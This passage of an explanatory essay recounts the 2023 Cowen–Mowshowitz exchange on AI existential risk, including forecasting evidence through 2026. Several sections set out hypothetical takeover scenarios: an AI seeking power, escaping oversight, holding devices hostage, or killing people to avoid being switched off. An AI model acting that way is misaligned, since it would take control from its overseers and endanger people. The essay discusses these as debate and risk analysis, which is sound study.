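# Zvi Mowshowitz's March 2023 reply to Tyler Cowen on AI and existential risk

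## Cowen's essay and the five points on which Mowshowitz disagreed

In late March 2023 two American writers, Tyler Cowen and Zvi Mowshowitz, disagreed in public about whether society should press on with artificial intelligence (AI) even though it might destroy humanity. Cowen is an economist at George Mason University who co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution and directs Emergent Ventures, a philanthropic project. Mowshowitz writes a newsletter that follows AI week by week, and he had voiced this worry years earlier. *Why so little AI risk on rationalist-adjacent blogs?*, a survey of where bloggers stood on the subject, quotes him in December 2017 predicting that advanced AI would by default wipe out all value in the universe. Cowen argued for going ahead, and Mowshowitz answered him almost line by line.

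Both men use three terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing nearly everything people value in the future. This could include a world where people survive but have no control over anything that matters. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers or users intend.

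The exchange took place about two weeks after OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced GPT-4 on 14 March (excerpted in Willison 2023). In *AI #5*, his roundup for the week of the dispute, Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI had just begun connecting GPT-4 to outside services, including email, and that an open letter had called for a moratorium on training anything more powerful. Cowen was already a keen user of language models, and he and his co-blogger Alex Tabarrok had just released a paper on learning and teaching economics with them. In March, Cowen had also quoted the psychologist Steven Pinker on Marginal Revolution (2023), dismissing extinction arguments as one dubious assumption stacked on another. Cowen called Pinker harsh but said his own view was "not far from his".

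### Cowen's argument

Cowen set out his position in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a short and conversational essay on Marginal Revolution. Put in order, its steps are these:

1. Recent life has been "outside of history", at least for most Americans. For all of Cowen's lifetime and a bit more, the United States dominated much of the world, Americans were relatively safe, and no truly radical technological change took place. Cowen calls this condition stasis. Only people who remember the Second World War, or whom the army drafted for Korea or Vietnam, have known much else.
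2. AI ends the technological half of that stasis. American dominance might end soon too, depending on Ukraine and Taiwan. Cowen expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably, though he grants that the bad will be large in absolute terms.
3. Nobody foresees the medium- or long-run effects of a radical technology. People at the start of printing or of the fossil fuel era had no real idea what was coming, and neither did the first users of fire. Going ahead was still right. Cowen connects the printing press with the scientific and industrial revolutions, and also with the Wars of Religion and the writings of Lenin and Hitler, and he thinks anyone replaying history would take it "in a heartbeat".
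4. Every specific scenario for AI is therefore a distant possibility, extinction included. The right attitude is what he calls radical agnosticism. People who argue themselves into expecting catastrophe have talked themselves into an illusion of predictability, helped by the fact that destruction is easier to describe than a future that holds together.
5. Stasis is ending whatever anyone does. Cowen imagines a critic asking whether he would board a plane under radical uncertainty (uncertainty so deep that no well-founded probabilities exist) about its landing. He replies that people will face that uncertainty anyway.
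6. AI at least offers something in return. It makes intelligence more freely available, may help against other existential risks, and could prolong American leadership. Waiting might hand the technology to China, and Cowen sees no international agreement on offer.
7. So "we should take the plunge". In his view society already has.

Cowen changes the question partway through. In the steps about prediction, he tries to remove a reason for stopping. Once he reaches the end of stasis, he asks whether "we at least get something for our trouble" instead of whether to go ahead. A reader can accept either half without the other. They might think extinction quite likely but believe that nobody can stop the technology, or share Cowen's agnosticism and still want it to come more slowly.

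Cowen's agnosticism also has limits. In *Thinking about Life with AI* (2023), on the philosophers' news site Daily Nous, Justin Weinberg observed that Cowen makes a bold prediction when he says AI will very likely overturn "most of our apple carts". Cowen's expectation that the good will exceed the bad is another bold prediction. He can reply that he forecasts only the size and general direction of the change, not the details of how it will unfold. But then he needs to explain which broad forecasts are permissible, and Mowshowitz presses him on that.

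Cowen supports constructive work on alignment, "just as we do with all other technologies", and has funded some of it through Emergent Ventures. With that comparison, he treats alignment as the sort of improvement every technology needs along the way, and does not ask that it be solved before development continues.

On 4 May 2023 The Free Press, an American online publication, reprinted the essay as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023). The new title moved the emphasis from existential risk to inevitability. In the introduction, the editor likewise wrote that the question was no longer whether to have the technology, only how to harness it. The argument did not change, but one addition to Cowen's reprinted text (2023) defines AGI as AI so good that it is "indistinguishable from human intelligence". This is a lower bar than the case Mowshowitz worries about most, in which AI is faster and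 more capable than people.

### Mowshowitz's reply

The main posts appeared within about a week. The recommendation site upcarta (2023) lists Cowen's essay under 27 March. Mowshowitz published his reply between that day and 29 March, when Cowen linked to it in a roundup on Marginal Revolution (2023), writing "Zvi responds at length" and offering no counterargument. By 30 March the blogger Scott Alexander had accused Cowen of inferring safety from ignorance in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, and Cowen had answered him. Alexander noted in *Open Thread 270*, posted shortly before 5 April, that he had replied to Cowen's answer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who was writing about alignment at the time, sought a middle position in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*.

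Mowshowitz reproduced Cowen's whole essay, put his replies between the paragraphs, and added a summary at the end. This format lets readers check each objection against the passage it concerns, but it also makes the reply long and somewhat repetitive, and the main disagreements become clear only in the summary. He reads the essay as an application of Cowen's earlier book *Stubborn Attachments*, whose central idea, as he understands it, is that growth and prosperity create more value over the long run, even if that value takes forms people today would not choose.

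Mowshowitz agrees with much of Cowen's essay. He thinks the printing press was good, along with almost every other invention of the past 10,000 years. He goes further than Cowen in saying that most of the technologies societies have suppressed or slowed would also have been good, with exceptions that include bioweapons and research that makes viruses more dangerous. He shares Cowen's wish for more economic growth and less regulation, and complains that America blocks housing, clean energy and new medicines. He expects "great and positive things" from systems like GPT-4 and finds their direct risks fully acceptable. His one reservation is the risk of what comes after them, and he has no hope of preventing GPT-5.

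Mowshowitz says he would almost always side with Cowen if the subject were a tool without intelligence of its own. He thinks sufficiently advanced AI is different in kind, because it creates an intelligence stronger and faster than that of humans. He can therefore accept Cowen's whole account of past inventions and still deny that it applies to such AI.

His summary contains five disagreements:

1. **Narrow scenarios.** Mowshowitz gives far more probability than Cowen to particular stories of fast catastrophe, such as an AI system that improves itself, seeks power and wins before anyone notices a contest.
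2. **All the other outcomes.** Even with those stories set aside, he expects most futures containing sufficiently powerful AI to be existentially bad, where Cowen seems to him to presume that things mostly work out.
3. **Prediction.** He thinks people can make useful predictions beyond the short term, and he understands Cowen to deny it.
4. **Whether the matter is already decided.** Cowen holds that America cannot stop China or strike a deal with it and so must go ahead, while Mowshowitz thinks coordination is difficult but not hopeless.
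5. **Living outside history.** He rejects Cowen's picture of the recent past as a time when technology moved unusually slowly and disrupted little.

Prediction differs from the other points because, if Cowen is right that nobody can foresee the effects of AI, the details of any argument about how it will behave are irrelevant. Cowen makes this point himself when he warns readers against obsessive debates over the technology. Mowshowitz thinks the details matter very much. He takes the narrow scenarios seriously, but says his worry does not depend on them, because most outcomes are bad whichever one comes true.

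### Have Americans been living outside history?

Mowshowitz disputes both parts of Cowen's account of stasis, the claim about technology and the claim about power and safety. He recalls that within his own lifetime people went from having rotary telephones, no internet and almost no computers to spending most of their days on phones, computers and the internet. He asks how much of human history saw faster technological change than the last 50 years. He credits safety mostly to other advances and to what he calls absurd trade-offs made in its name, and only slightly to American dominance. He adds that life is also very safe in many places outside America, and he does not expect the end of American dominance to put him in physical danger.

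Mowshowitz's most vivid counterexample is Covid. He can find no precedent for how quickly daily life changed in March 2020, and almost all of the changes were for the worse. He asked GPT-4 how many earlier transformations had been as rapid and as large. It answered zero, and gave the Black Death, the Industrial Revolution and the Second World War as the nearest candidates. Mowshowitz accepts that those events mattered far more in the long run but says they worked more slowly. A chatbot's answer is thin support for a claim about all of history, and many people in invaded countries have seen their lives change just as abruptly. The pandemic was also not a technological change, so it counts against Cowen's picture of a calm and protected era but not against his claim about technology.

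Mowshowitz also points to culture, where he believed norms had shifted faster in the previous ten years than in most decades of history. His children's lives, he wrote, were not much like his own childhood. More than once in the previous five years, he had seriously worked through how social order in the United States might break down. None of those breakdowns had happened by the time he wrote, so his scenarios are better evidence of how unsettled the period felt to an attentive observer than of how unsettled it was.

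Noah Smith, an economist who writes the newsletter Noahpinion, objected to the same premise on 28 March. He called Cowen's essay very good but said that people had been living with radical technological change for over a decade. By May he had expanded on this in *How technology has changed the world since I was young*, which the blog Elezea (2023) quoted that month. His evidence is more systematic than Mowshowitz's. About a third of Americans are online "almost constantly". Dating apps have overtaken friends and work as the main way couples meet. People spent millennia making maps, landmarks and road names to avoid getting lost, and satellite navigation has nearly eliminated that danger. Anyone can look up almost anything, and the internet keeps a record of what people once said and forgot. Smith suspects that people play down such changes to avoid feeling overwhelmed. Our World in Data's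 *Technology over the long run* (2023), published a month before the exchange, similarly warns that it is easy to underestimate how much the world can change within a lifetime.

Cowen does not take up this objection in his answer to Alexander, but his earlier work suggests what he could say. *The Great Stagnation* argues, as its subtitle puts it, that America "ate the low-hanging fruit" of modern history. On that view, the test of radical change is what an economy can produce and how people live materially, and by that test the decades since the early 1970s look slow. Smith himself provides the best illustration, from a 2011 piece by the economist Paul Krugman. The people who owned Krugman's kitchen in 1957 had no microwave but otherwise lived much as he did. In 1918, 39 years earlier, a horse-drawn wagon would have delivered ice for the icebox, and nearly half of Americans lived on farms,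 most of them without electricity. Growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain, has also been slower since about 1973.

Smith cites the economist Dietrich Vollrath, who found that factors such as education, geographic mobility and the age of the population could account for the entire slowdown, even if technology itself had not slowed. He also argues that market output misses much of what technology does, because technology changes what people do all day whether or not they would pay for the change. The second argument is more persuasive, but it narrows the dispute. Smith and Mowshowitz are describing how people spend their time and deal with one another, which has changed enormously since 1990. Cowen can accept that and still hold that nothing since the 1970s compares with electricity or running water. Further or Alternatively's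 *AI risks* (2023), a blog post surveying the exchange on 30 March, called the point that Smith disputed the "most obviously correct bit" of the essay.

Mowshowitz thinks Cowen uses the premise to make waiting look worse. If people must leave a sheltered existence for a dangerous one with or without AI, a gamble on AI looks better, perhaps even one with a substantial risk of ruin, though Cowen never explicitly says he would accept such a risk. But if people have already come through decades of upheaval in reasonable safety, the end of stasis is less alarming and a large gamble is harder to justify. Mowshowitz concedes that Cowen has a point, especially since existing AI systems will cause a great deal of disruption by themselves.

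Still, Cowen could drop his description of the past without much loss, because he needs only the claim that AI will bring changes for which nobody's experience has prepared them. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with that claim, even for futures in which AI develops slowly. Smith rejects Cowen's description of the past outright but likes his conclusion that people should embrace the change instead of trying to hold it back. When Smith reposted his own essay in early 2026 as *How technology has already changed the world in my lifetime*, he wrote that AI had radically altered the software industry within a few months. But he was unsure whether AI or the internet had been the more wrenching change, though he added that AI was just getting started.

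## Does not knowing the future make AI less worrying?

Cowen's argument about prediction relies on a distinction the economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and kept "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. A casino faces risk because it knows the chance of every number on the roulette wheel, and it sets its payouts to match. The founder of a company selling something nobody has sold before cannot calculate the odds, and so faces radical uncertainty, also called Knightian uncertainty.

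Giving human extinction a low probability is different from being radically uncertain about it. Anyone who puts the chance at 1% is claiming to know a good deal, because they are saying that the world will almost certainly avoid extinction. They need reasons for that, as does anyone who says 60%. Under radical uncertainty, there are no grounds for either figure. Cowen's essay on Marginal Revolution calls the uncertainty about AI radical, but it also calls existential risk "a distant possibility", which sounds very much like a low probability.

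### From ignorance to a distant possibility

Cowen uses his historical examples to get from one to the other. If people can foresee where AI leads only imperfectly and in the short term, then any particular story about the long term is one of a great many, each unlikely. Extinction is one of these stories, and he says its place among them "simply should not impress you very much".

The doubtful step in Cowen's argument is treating extinction as a single scenario. One reader of Mowshowitz's reply was puzzled that uncertainty could count against a risk, since people usually assume the opposite. Mowshowitz answered that Cowen's argument works against any particular risk, and that Cowen apparently sees this risk as a particular one. But if hundreds of different scenarios end in extinction, each can be unlikely without extinction being unlikely.

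Cowen also thinks that arguing at length about the future is misleading. Destroying is easier than creating, and easier to describe, so people who reason from a blank slate grow more pessimistic the longer they talk. He writes that at some point a person's "inner Hayekian" should pull them away from such worries, referring to Friedrich Hayek, the economist who stressed how little any one person can know about a complex society.

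Mowshowitz replies that this does not describe how most worried people think. He almost never hears anyone argue from destruction being easier than creation. He hears instead that, in the long run, somebody will build a dangerous system unless everyone is prevented from building one, and that preventing everyone is much harder. Once such a system exists, it can freely create or destroy. This reply only partly answers Cowen, because he is describing a bias, and people seldom cite their biases as premises. But a bias towards pessimism would only justify lowering an estimate of the risk, and Cowen does not indicate by how much, so nobody can tell whether the corrected estimate would be small.

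### Growth as a policy for the ignorant

Mowshowitz traces all this to *Stubborn Attachments*, which he reads as arguing for growth partly because we can't know the future. If nobody can tell which actions will improve the world a century from now, it makes sense to favour growth, which has made life better under very different conditions.

Mowshowitz accepts much of this. If AGI were physically impossible, he would think the argument right at the margin for many people and most policy choices, though he still would not agree with it entirely. He reasons that human wants and decisions would keep shaping what the economy produced. Societies might get stuck in bad arrangements, but he would worry about that far less than most people do. He does not think human wants would still shape what the economy produces if AI outmatched people. If he is right, Cowen's rule depends on a forecast that people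 will still be the ones deciding, even though it does not require anyone to know what they will build.

### Can broad predictions succeed where detailed ones fail?

Mowshowitz also asks how Cowen knows that nobody foresaw the effects of past inventions. He thinks someone in 1440 could have predicted the broad effects of printing very well, and he guesses that many people did, though he names none.

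Mowshowitz's main example is fire. He argues that nobody at the first campfire could have foreseen the details of human history, but someone could have predicted that people would harness more of nature, multiply, dominate the Earth and destroy much of what other animals value. He compares this with the Greek myth of Prometheus. In the version he learned, the gods forbade people fire because it would let them displace the gods, just as the gods had displaced the Titans. The myth illustrates his point but is poor evidence of foresight, because the Greeks told it long after people began using fire. His industrial example is stronger. He suggests that an observer early in the Industrial Revolution could have predicted that whoever mastered industry would rapidly dominate the globe. That forecast would have been correct, and it required no knowledge of railways or machine guns. But this example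 also relies on hindsight, and Mowshowitz does not count the broad predictions that people made with equal confidence and got wrong.

Mowshowitz also argues that some predictions need no historical precedent. If an expanding alien civilisation that did not care about humans arrived tomorrow, he says, everyone would die. He considers his core view of AI risk nearly as secure as the rule that raising a price lowers the quantity people buy, which economists trust without knowing which customers will stop buying. His view may not deserve such confidence, but Cowen can hardly reject all predictions of this type, since he makes broad forecasts himself.

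Mowshowitz therefore asks what Cowen means by a "specific scenario". "An AI system copies itself onto servers in three countries and releases a virus in June" is specific, but "Control of the future passes from people to machines" could come true in countless ways. Mowshowitz objects that calling all futures equally distant has nothing to do with probability when the person who says it can divide up the futures however they like.

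### The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

Alexander made a similar objection on Astral Codex Ten. He called it the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy to infer that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. He said that people had used this reasoning for years to dismiss the idea that advanced AI might arrive soon, even though events with unknown timing sometimes happen soon.

Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted an alien starship 100 miles long heading for Earth. Nobody has any idea what will happen, but few people would find that reassuring. He then tries three ways to improve Cowen's argument and rejects them all.

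The first appeals to base rates, meaning how often something has happened in similar cases. Things that kill all of humanity are very rare, so without strong evidence people should assume that AI will not. Alexander replies that the answer depends on which cases count as similar. None of the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near 0%. But he says that a more intelligent species has succeeded its predecessor about a dozen times in human evolution and wiped it out every time, which suggests a risk near 100%. The biology behind the second count is doubtful, since a population that gradually evolves into another has not been killed by it. Still, Alexander needs the count only to show that the choice of comparison has to be argued for, which he thinks Cowen has not done.

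On the second reading, perhaps a hundred things could happen and extinction is only one of them, so its chance is 1%. The aliens, for example, might be scientists, missionaries or traders short of uranium. Alexander objects that these possibilities are not equally specific or equally likely, and that he could get the estimate below 0.5% by inventing more of them.

On the third reading, anything unproven has no chance of happening. Alexander recalls the doctors who said early in the Covid pandemic that there was no evidence of the virus spreading between people. Nobody had studied the question yet, and the virus did spread that way. When proof is missing, he says, people have to make a best guess. His own is a 33% chance that AI causes human extinction. He complains that "distant possibility" could mean anything from 1% to 33%, which lets Cowen sound open-minded without committing himself.

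### Cowen's protest

Cowen answered on 30 March in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023). He called himself a big fan of Alexander's but described the post as "a gross misrepresentation of what I wrote". He is clearly right that he never said everything would be fine, and he expected the harm from AI to be large in absolute terms. He also complained that Alexander had ignored his claim that AI is coming anyway and his argument about China. Alexander did say almost nothing about either, but these points affect what people should do about the danger without making it smaller.

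Cowen's other complaints are more mixed. He said that Alexander had not engaged with historical reasoning. Alexander had, but by counting cases, which is probably not what Cowen meant. Cowen fairly accused him of overlooking the pessimistic bias of long arguments, since Alexander quoted that passage in full and never replied to it. Cowen also mentioned the idea that nobody can make AI safer until they see more progress, but this is not in his original essay. Finally, he said that Alexander had failed to consider Hayek and Knightian uncertainty. This complaint matters most here because it challenges Alexander's habit of putting a number on everything.

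Cowen also said that people worried about AI needed to widen the kinds of argument they could handle "by a lot". He asked why no clergy, politicians or historians were prominent among the signers of the open letter calling for a pause. He saw this as the same arrogance public health authorities had shown during the pandemic, when they had expertise but understood society as a whole poorly. Alexander had also compared Cowen's reasoning to that of pandemic doctors, his example of bad reasoning.

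In his newsletter the following week, Mowshowitz suggested that Alexander and Cowen were drawing on different background sources. Alexander builds on years of posts from his own blogs and from LessWrong, the forum where much of the case for AI risk took shape. Cowen builds on *Stubborn Attachments*, writers from many fields, and his sense of how officials in Washington think, and he thinks his critics should seek these sources out. According to Mowshowitz, Alexander accepts all of this but thinks it reveals little about what a highly capable AI system would physically do. He compared the situation to climate change, where political obstacles do not make the warming less harmful. Mowshowitz sympathised with Alexander's difficulty in following Cowen. Mowshowitz's diagnosis is convincing, and it suggests that Alexander and Cowen disagreed partly about which question they were discussing.

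### What ignorance does to the numbers

Suppose someone knows nothing about how AI will turn out, so they give every outcome the same chance. They list 100 outcomes, one of which is extinction, and get a 1% chance of extinction. A second person who knows just as little lists only two outcomes, that people stay in control or that they do not, and gets a 50% chance of disaster. Losing control is a wider category than extinction, but that does not explain the difference. Neither person knows more than the other, and their estimates differ only because they divided the possibilities differently.

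The same thing happens with a single question, even though nothing about AI has changed. If the second person splits the bad outcome into losing control suddenly and losing it gradually, the chance of losing control rises from 50% to 67%. If they instead split the good outcome into control through law and control through technical safeguards, the chance of losing control falls to 33%.

This defeats the reading of Cowen on which extinction is unlikely because it is one possibility among many. But it also counts against the rule Alexander ends with, that people who are totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. His example is the nonsense question "are bloxors greeblic?" Under this rule, there is a 50% chance that the aliens on the starship have come to kill everyone, a 50% chance that they have come only to study humanity, and a 50% chance that they have come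 only to buy uranium. These outcomes exclude one another, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 100%, yet here they add up to 150%. A yes-or-no question also divides the possibilities into parts, and Alexander had already explained why nobody can assume that the parts are equally likely.

Mowshowitz could answer that the rule is only for statements about which people know nothing, and that he did not use it to reach 33%. He says that figure came from a lot of thought, although the post does not set out the reasoning. His main objection therefore survives without the rule. Ignorance alone cannot show that a risk is small or that it is large. Someone who takes Knight seriously could refuse to give any number and still have to decide what to do, but they would have to stop calling the risk a "distant possibility" as well as giving up 33% and 50%.

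Cowen's better defence is that many earlier technologies frightened people and turned out well. That record is evidence, and citing it doesn't require claiming that we know nothing about the future. The argument holds only if AI is the same kind of technology as the printing press, and Mowshowitz thinks an AI that outmatches people is not.

### How forecasts have fared since

The years since 2023 offer a partial test of the claim that no one can predict the future of AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated the pace of progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but anyone who expected what they promised within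 six months to take six to 18 months would have done well.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
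| When AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, asked in December 2024) | September 2026 |

Most of these misses were in the same direction, and people can learn from errors like that, so even an error of nearly three decades by people who work in the field supports Cowen less than it seems to. Todd says he had been unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and that his forecasts improved once he corrected for this. His broad expectation that the main sources of progress would keep working has held up so far, but several of his numbers have not. This fits Mowshowitz's view of prediction fairly well. It does not refute Cowen, because 18 months is the short term, and he always allowed for imperfect predictions over such periods.

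Forecasting what AI can do is also different from forecasting its effects on the world. Todd and most other forecasters badly underestimated the technology, yet they correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. Forecasters can track capabilities on a test and extend the trend, but the effects also depend on who uses a system, what they want from it and how everyone else reacts.

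The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* has more direct evidence. In 2022 the institute gathered 169 superforecasters and specialists to predict threats to humanity, and 38 of the 172 questions it asked now have answers. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the results that occurred an average chance of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. The institute also compared people's short-run accuracy, on subjects that included energy and weapons as well as AI, with their views about existential risk, and the correlations were all close to zero. This weakens Aschenbrenner's 2023 point that people who foresaw AI's progress are among the worried, but it doesn't support the unworried either.

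Whether AI that outmatches people would lead to catastrophe is hard to predict partly because it is a causal question. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander separates ordinary forecasts, such as who will win an election, from causal ones, such as whether that victory would damage the economy. AI forecasters now match or beat the best people at ordinary questions, but nobody has shown that they are as good at causal ones. To study how well AI systems handle causal questions, researchers at the institute are using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can load a saved position, change one thing and play on to see what difference it makes. Nobody can do that with the first AI system to outmatch people, so beliefs about its effects have to rest on arguments about how such a system would behave.

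## Are most outcomes bad once AI outmatches people?

Mowshowitz's answer is yes, for reasons he calls robust because they do not depend on any detailed story of how AI takes over. He scatters the argument through his replies to Cowen, but it has five premises:

1. AI will become more intelligent than people, work faster and be able to copy itself.
2. Somebody will give such a system a goal, and many of these goals will be ambitious and open-ended.
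3. For almost any ambitious goal, taking control of the future is the most reliable way to succeed, so a system that can take control will do so.
4. Much more powerful things take over from much less powerful ones, and it is very hard to stop AI from doing this even under ideal conditions.
5. Most futures that people do not steer hold little that people value.

Mowshowitz concludes that most outcomes are existentially bad by his own values. He accepts that someone could be content for a stranger kind of intelligence to replace humanity, but he simply disagrees. He also warns that the resulting universe might not contain much intelligence.

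### The narrow scenarios

Mowshowitz also thinks the detailed stories of catastrophe are likely, and he sees them as the natural default, though he does not put their probability at 99%. In these stories, an AI system improves its own design and seeks power because power helps with nearly every goal (instrumental convergence). Its intelligence does not give it good aims, since almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal (orthogonality). Its abilities may improve suddenly while its good behaviour fails to keep up (a "sharp left turn"), and it defeats people before anyone knows there is a conflict.

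Mowshowitz avoids resting his case on examples of catastrophe partly because of how people respond to them. In his newsletter in April 2023, he complained that sceptics call catastrophe impossible unless someone gives them an example, then treat the example as a firm forecast, find one step they doubt, and stop worrying. One reader of his reply was tired of stories in which AI performs "technological magic" with nanotechnology or irresistible persuasion, and in which the answer to any doubt is that the AI will improve itself until it can. Yet the same reader thought AI could be an existential threat without being superhuman, by breaking into most of the world's devices and holding them hostage. Another reader found the robust argument far more persuasive than the narrow one.

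The two arguments are less separate than Mowshowitz suggests, because both are weaker if instrumental convergence is wrong. He lists it among the ingredients of the narrow scenarios, but the robust argument also depends on it to explain why a system with an ordinary goal would take control.

He has a second argument for the same conclusion. Even if alignment took almost no effort or resources, he argues, competition between people would lead them to release AI systems to pursue all sorts of goals. Companies and governments that kept people in charge of every decision would lose to those that did not. Machines could then end up in control without any of them seizing it.

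### Would more capable AI take over?

The premise that AI will surpass people has become easier to accept since 2023. One reader of the reply doubted that the methods behind game-playing AI could produce general ability. A computer can play millions of games of Go against itself and score each one, but the reader thought nobody could define a similar reward for solving open problems in mathematics. AI solved a famous open problem in September 2026. Another reader called Mowshowitz's probabilities "entirely vibes-based" and pointed out that many mid-20th-century computer scientists had also thought superintelligence might be near. Someone replied that when such AI arrives is a separate question from what happens once it does. The robust argument is about the second question, so a mistaken date would not refute it. But this does not justify Mowshowitz's probabilities, and he gives no basis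 for them beyond the argument itself.

Some people hope to avoid the problem by building powerful AI that only answers questions and pursues no goals. Mowshowitz grants that this might be possible, but notes that people were already writing programs to turn GPT-4 into an agent, meaning a system that takes actions towards a goal. Developers now routinely build and sell agents, so the premise that people will build them needs little defence.

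The step from having a goal to taking control is more doubtful. A reader objected that a system can be very intelligent in many ways without trying to take over. The usual reply is that even if most systems behave, a few exceptions could ruin everything. Philosophers have raised the better objection that destructive conflict isn't likely just because power is useful. A bid for control can fail, and a system that might lose could do better by trading with people. Mowshowitz partly answers this by saying that a system will take control only if it is able to, and he is confident that it will be. His argument therefore depends on a large gap in power. If many AI systems of similar strength held one another in check, his premise about taking control would be weaker, and he would have to rely on competition gradually pushing people out.

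Readers also argued over whether the powerful displace the weak. One noted that dolphins have not wiped out shrimp, and that monkeys did not wipe out lions. Others answered that dolphins could not exterminate shrimp even if they wanted to, so the comparison only works for a species clever enough to have the option. Another reader observed that foragers with no concept of extinction wiped out most large mammals more than 10,000 years ago, and concluded that the real danger is power without understanding. But that is not reassuring if the more powerful side can destroy the weaker one without noticing.

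The animal examples support the claim that humans would lose control, since no other species has any say over what people do with the planet. They are weaker support for the claim that humans would die out, because people leave alive most species, which they either value or have no reason to kill. Whether AI would have a reason to kill people depends on its goals. It might do so to avoid being switched off, or because it needed their land.

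### Counting possible futures

Mowshowitz uses Cowen's own agnosticism against him to support the premise that most futures hold little value. He says that if we truly know nothing, we should consider most possible arrangements of matter, or most possible minds and their values, hardly any of which would be good for people.

That argument answers someone who claims total ignorance, but it is poor evidence about the actual future. Saying that most outcomes are bad requires a way of counting them, and Mowshowitz gives no reason to think these arrangements are all equally likely. Cowen's list of equally distant scenarios failed for the same reason. Almost every string of 100 letters is gibberish, but we don't expect gibberish from someone writing to a friend. Similarly, AI developers train their systems on human writing and reward the behaviour they want, rather than picking minds at random.

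Mowshowitz has a better version of the argument that doesn't depend on counting outcomes. He says Earth suits people because human intelligence has been shaping it unopposed, and that the results will change if something else starts to shape it. This is plausible, but it shows only that the future would follow the AI's aims. Whether that is bad depends on how far those aims differ from people's.

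Whether most outcomes are bad also depends on what counts as bad. A reader asked Mowshowitz how he would judge a future in which AI takes the galaxy but leaves people alone. The answer posted underneath was that keeping only the solar system would be orders of magnitude worse than some alternatives, but still better than never building AI. Someone who measures value by the total number of happy lives might consider this future almost as bad as extinction, because nearly all the possible lives would never exist. Most people living comfortably in the solar system would probably disagree. A claim that most outcomes are "existentially bad" can therefore cover both everyone dying and a future many people would gladly accept.

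### Can training give AI the right aims?

One of the more hopeful readers put the risk between 0.1% and 10%. A system trained on fixed batches of data has no control over what it learns from. The reader argued that it therefore has no incentive to manipulate people or learn to deceive them, and that developers can repeat the training until its good behaviour extends to new situations.

Other readers replied that future progress would probably come from letting AI practise open-ended tasks and rewarding success, which gives a system some control over its own experience. Developers have since come to rely heavily on this method, called reinforcement learning. Another reply was that making the first AGI systems safe would not stop somebody from building dangerous ones soon afterwards. The optimist's argument could be correct about one way of training AI and still not answer Mowshowitz, whose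 argument requires only one powerful system to go wrong.

Mowshowitz also expects safety methods that work now to stop working suddenly, at the worst possible time. Recent evidence on this comes from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

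If a model is safe mainly because it is weak, that safety will not last as models improve. Two weeks later, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the danger of AI speeding up AI research. The review again judged the risk of catastrophe low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Neither review found a safety method failing as capabilities rose, so Mowshowitz's forecast remains untested. But the reviews make it harder to argue that today's models are safe because the methods work.

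Mowshowitz still thinks the answer depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) says Anthropic's safety culture is relatively strong but probably still inadequate. He thinks the company can succeed if safety mainly requires careful operations and people who care about it. If the problem is much harder than that, he writes, "things look rather grim for everyone".

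### Cowen asks for a formal model

In April 2023, Cowen asked on Marginal Revolution (2023) for a refereed paper in a leading science journal, with a formal model or some kind of calibration, showing that the risk from AGI is fairly high. If the chance of catastrophe is 99%, 80% or even 30%, he wrote, surely someone can model the basic mechanics. Neither GPT-4 nor the people he thought should know could name such a paper. He said he had never seen Alexander or Mowshowitz point to one, though on most other subjects they would cite a great many sources.

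Cowen had looked at three papers and said they were "not close to counting", without discussing them individually. The first, Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, splits the route to catastrophe into six steps and multiplies their probabilities. The second, by Richard Ngo, then on OpenAI's governance team, and his co-authors, describes how modern training methods could produce misaligned AI. The third surveys unsolved problems in machine learning safety. None of them met Cowen's criteria. Carlsmith's report has numbers but had not gone through a leading journal, and the other two have no model that yields a probability.

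Ngo replied in the comments, and Cowen published his answer. Ngo agreed that people working on alignment should have set out their arguments in more formal papers. He knew of only one peer-reviewed paper that made the case for AI risk, and his own was under review at a conference. But he did not think a formal model would clarify much. He wanted to establish that misaligned, power-seeking AGI is a credible scientific hypothesis. He thought anyone who found it credible would agree that it deserved urgent study, whether they put the chance at 10% or 90%.

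This is a good reason to fund research, but it does not answer Cowen's complaint about people who announce high probabilities. How much people should give up to avoid the risk depends heavily on whether it is 10% or 90%.

Cowen repeated the challenge in May on the podcast EconTalk. According to the episode description in Cowen (2023), *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he also thought the worried were too willing to give the state more power over a risk that is far from certain. A forum post, *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, quotes his comparison with Covid and climate change, where people can examine models and test them against data. For AI, he said, there was not "a single model done". Readers of the post took this up in several ways:

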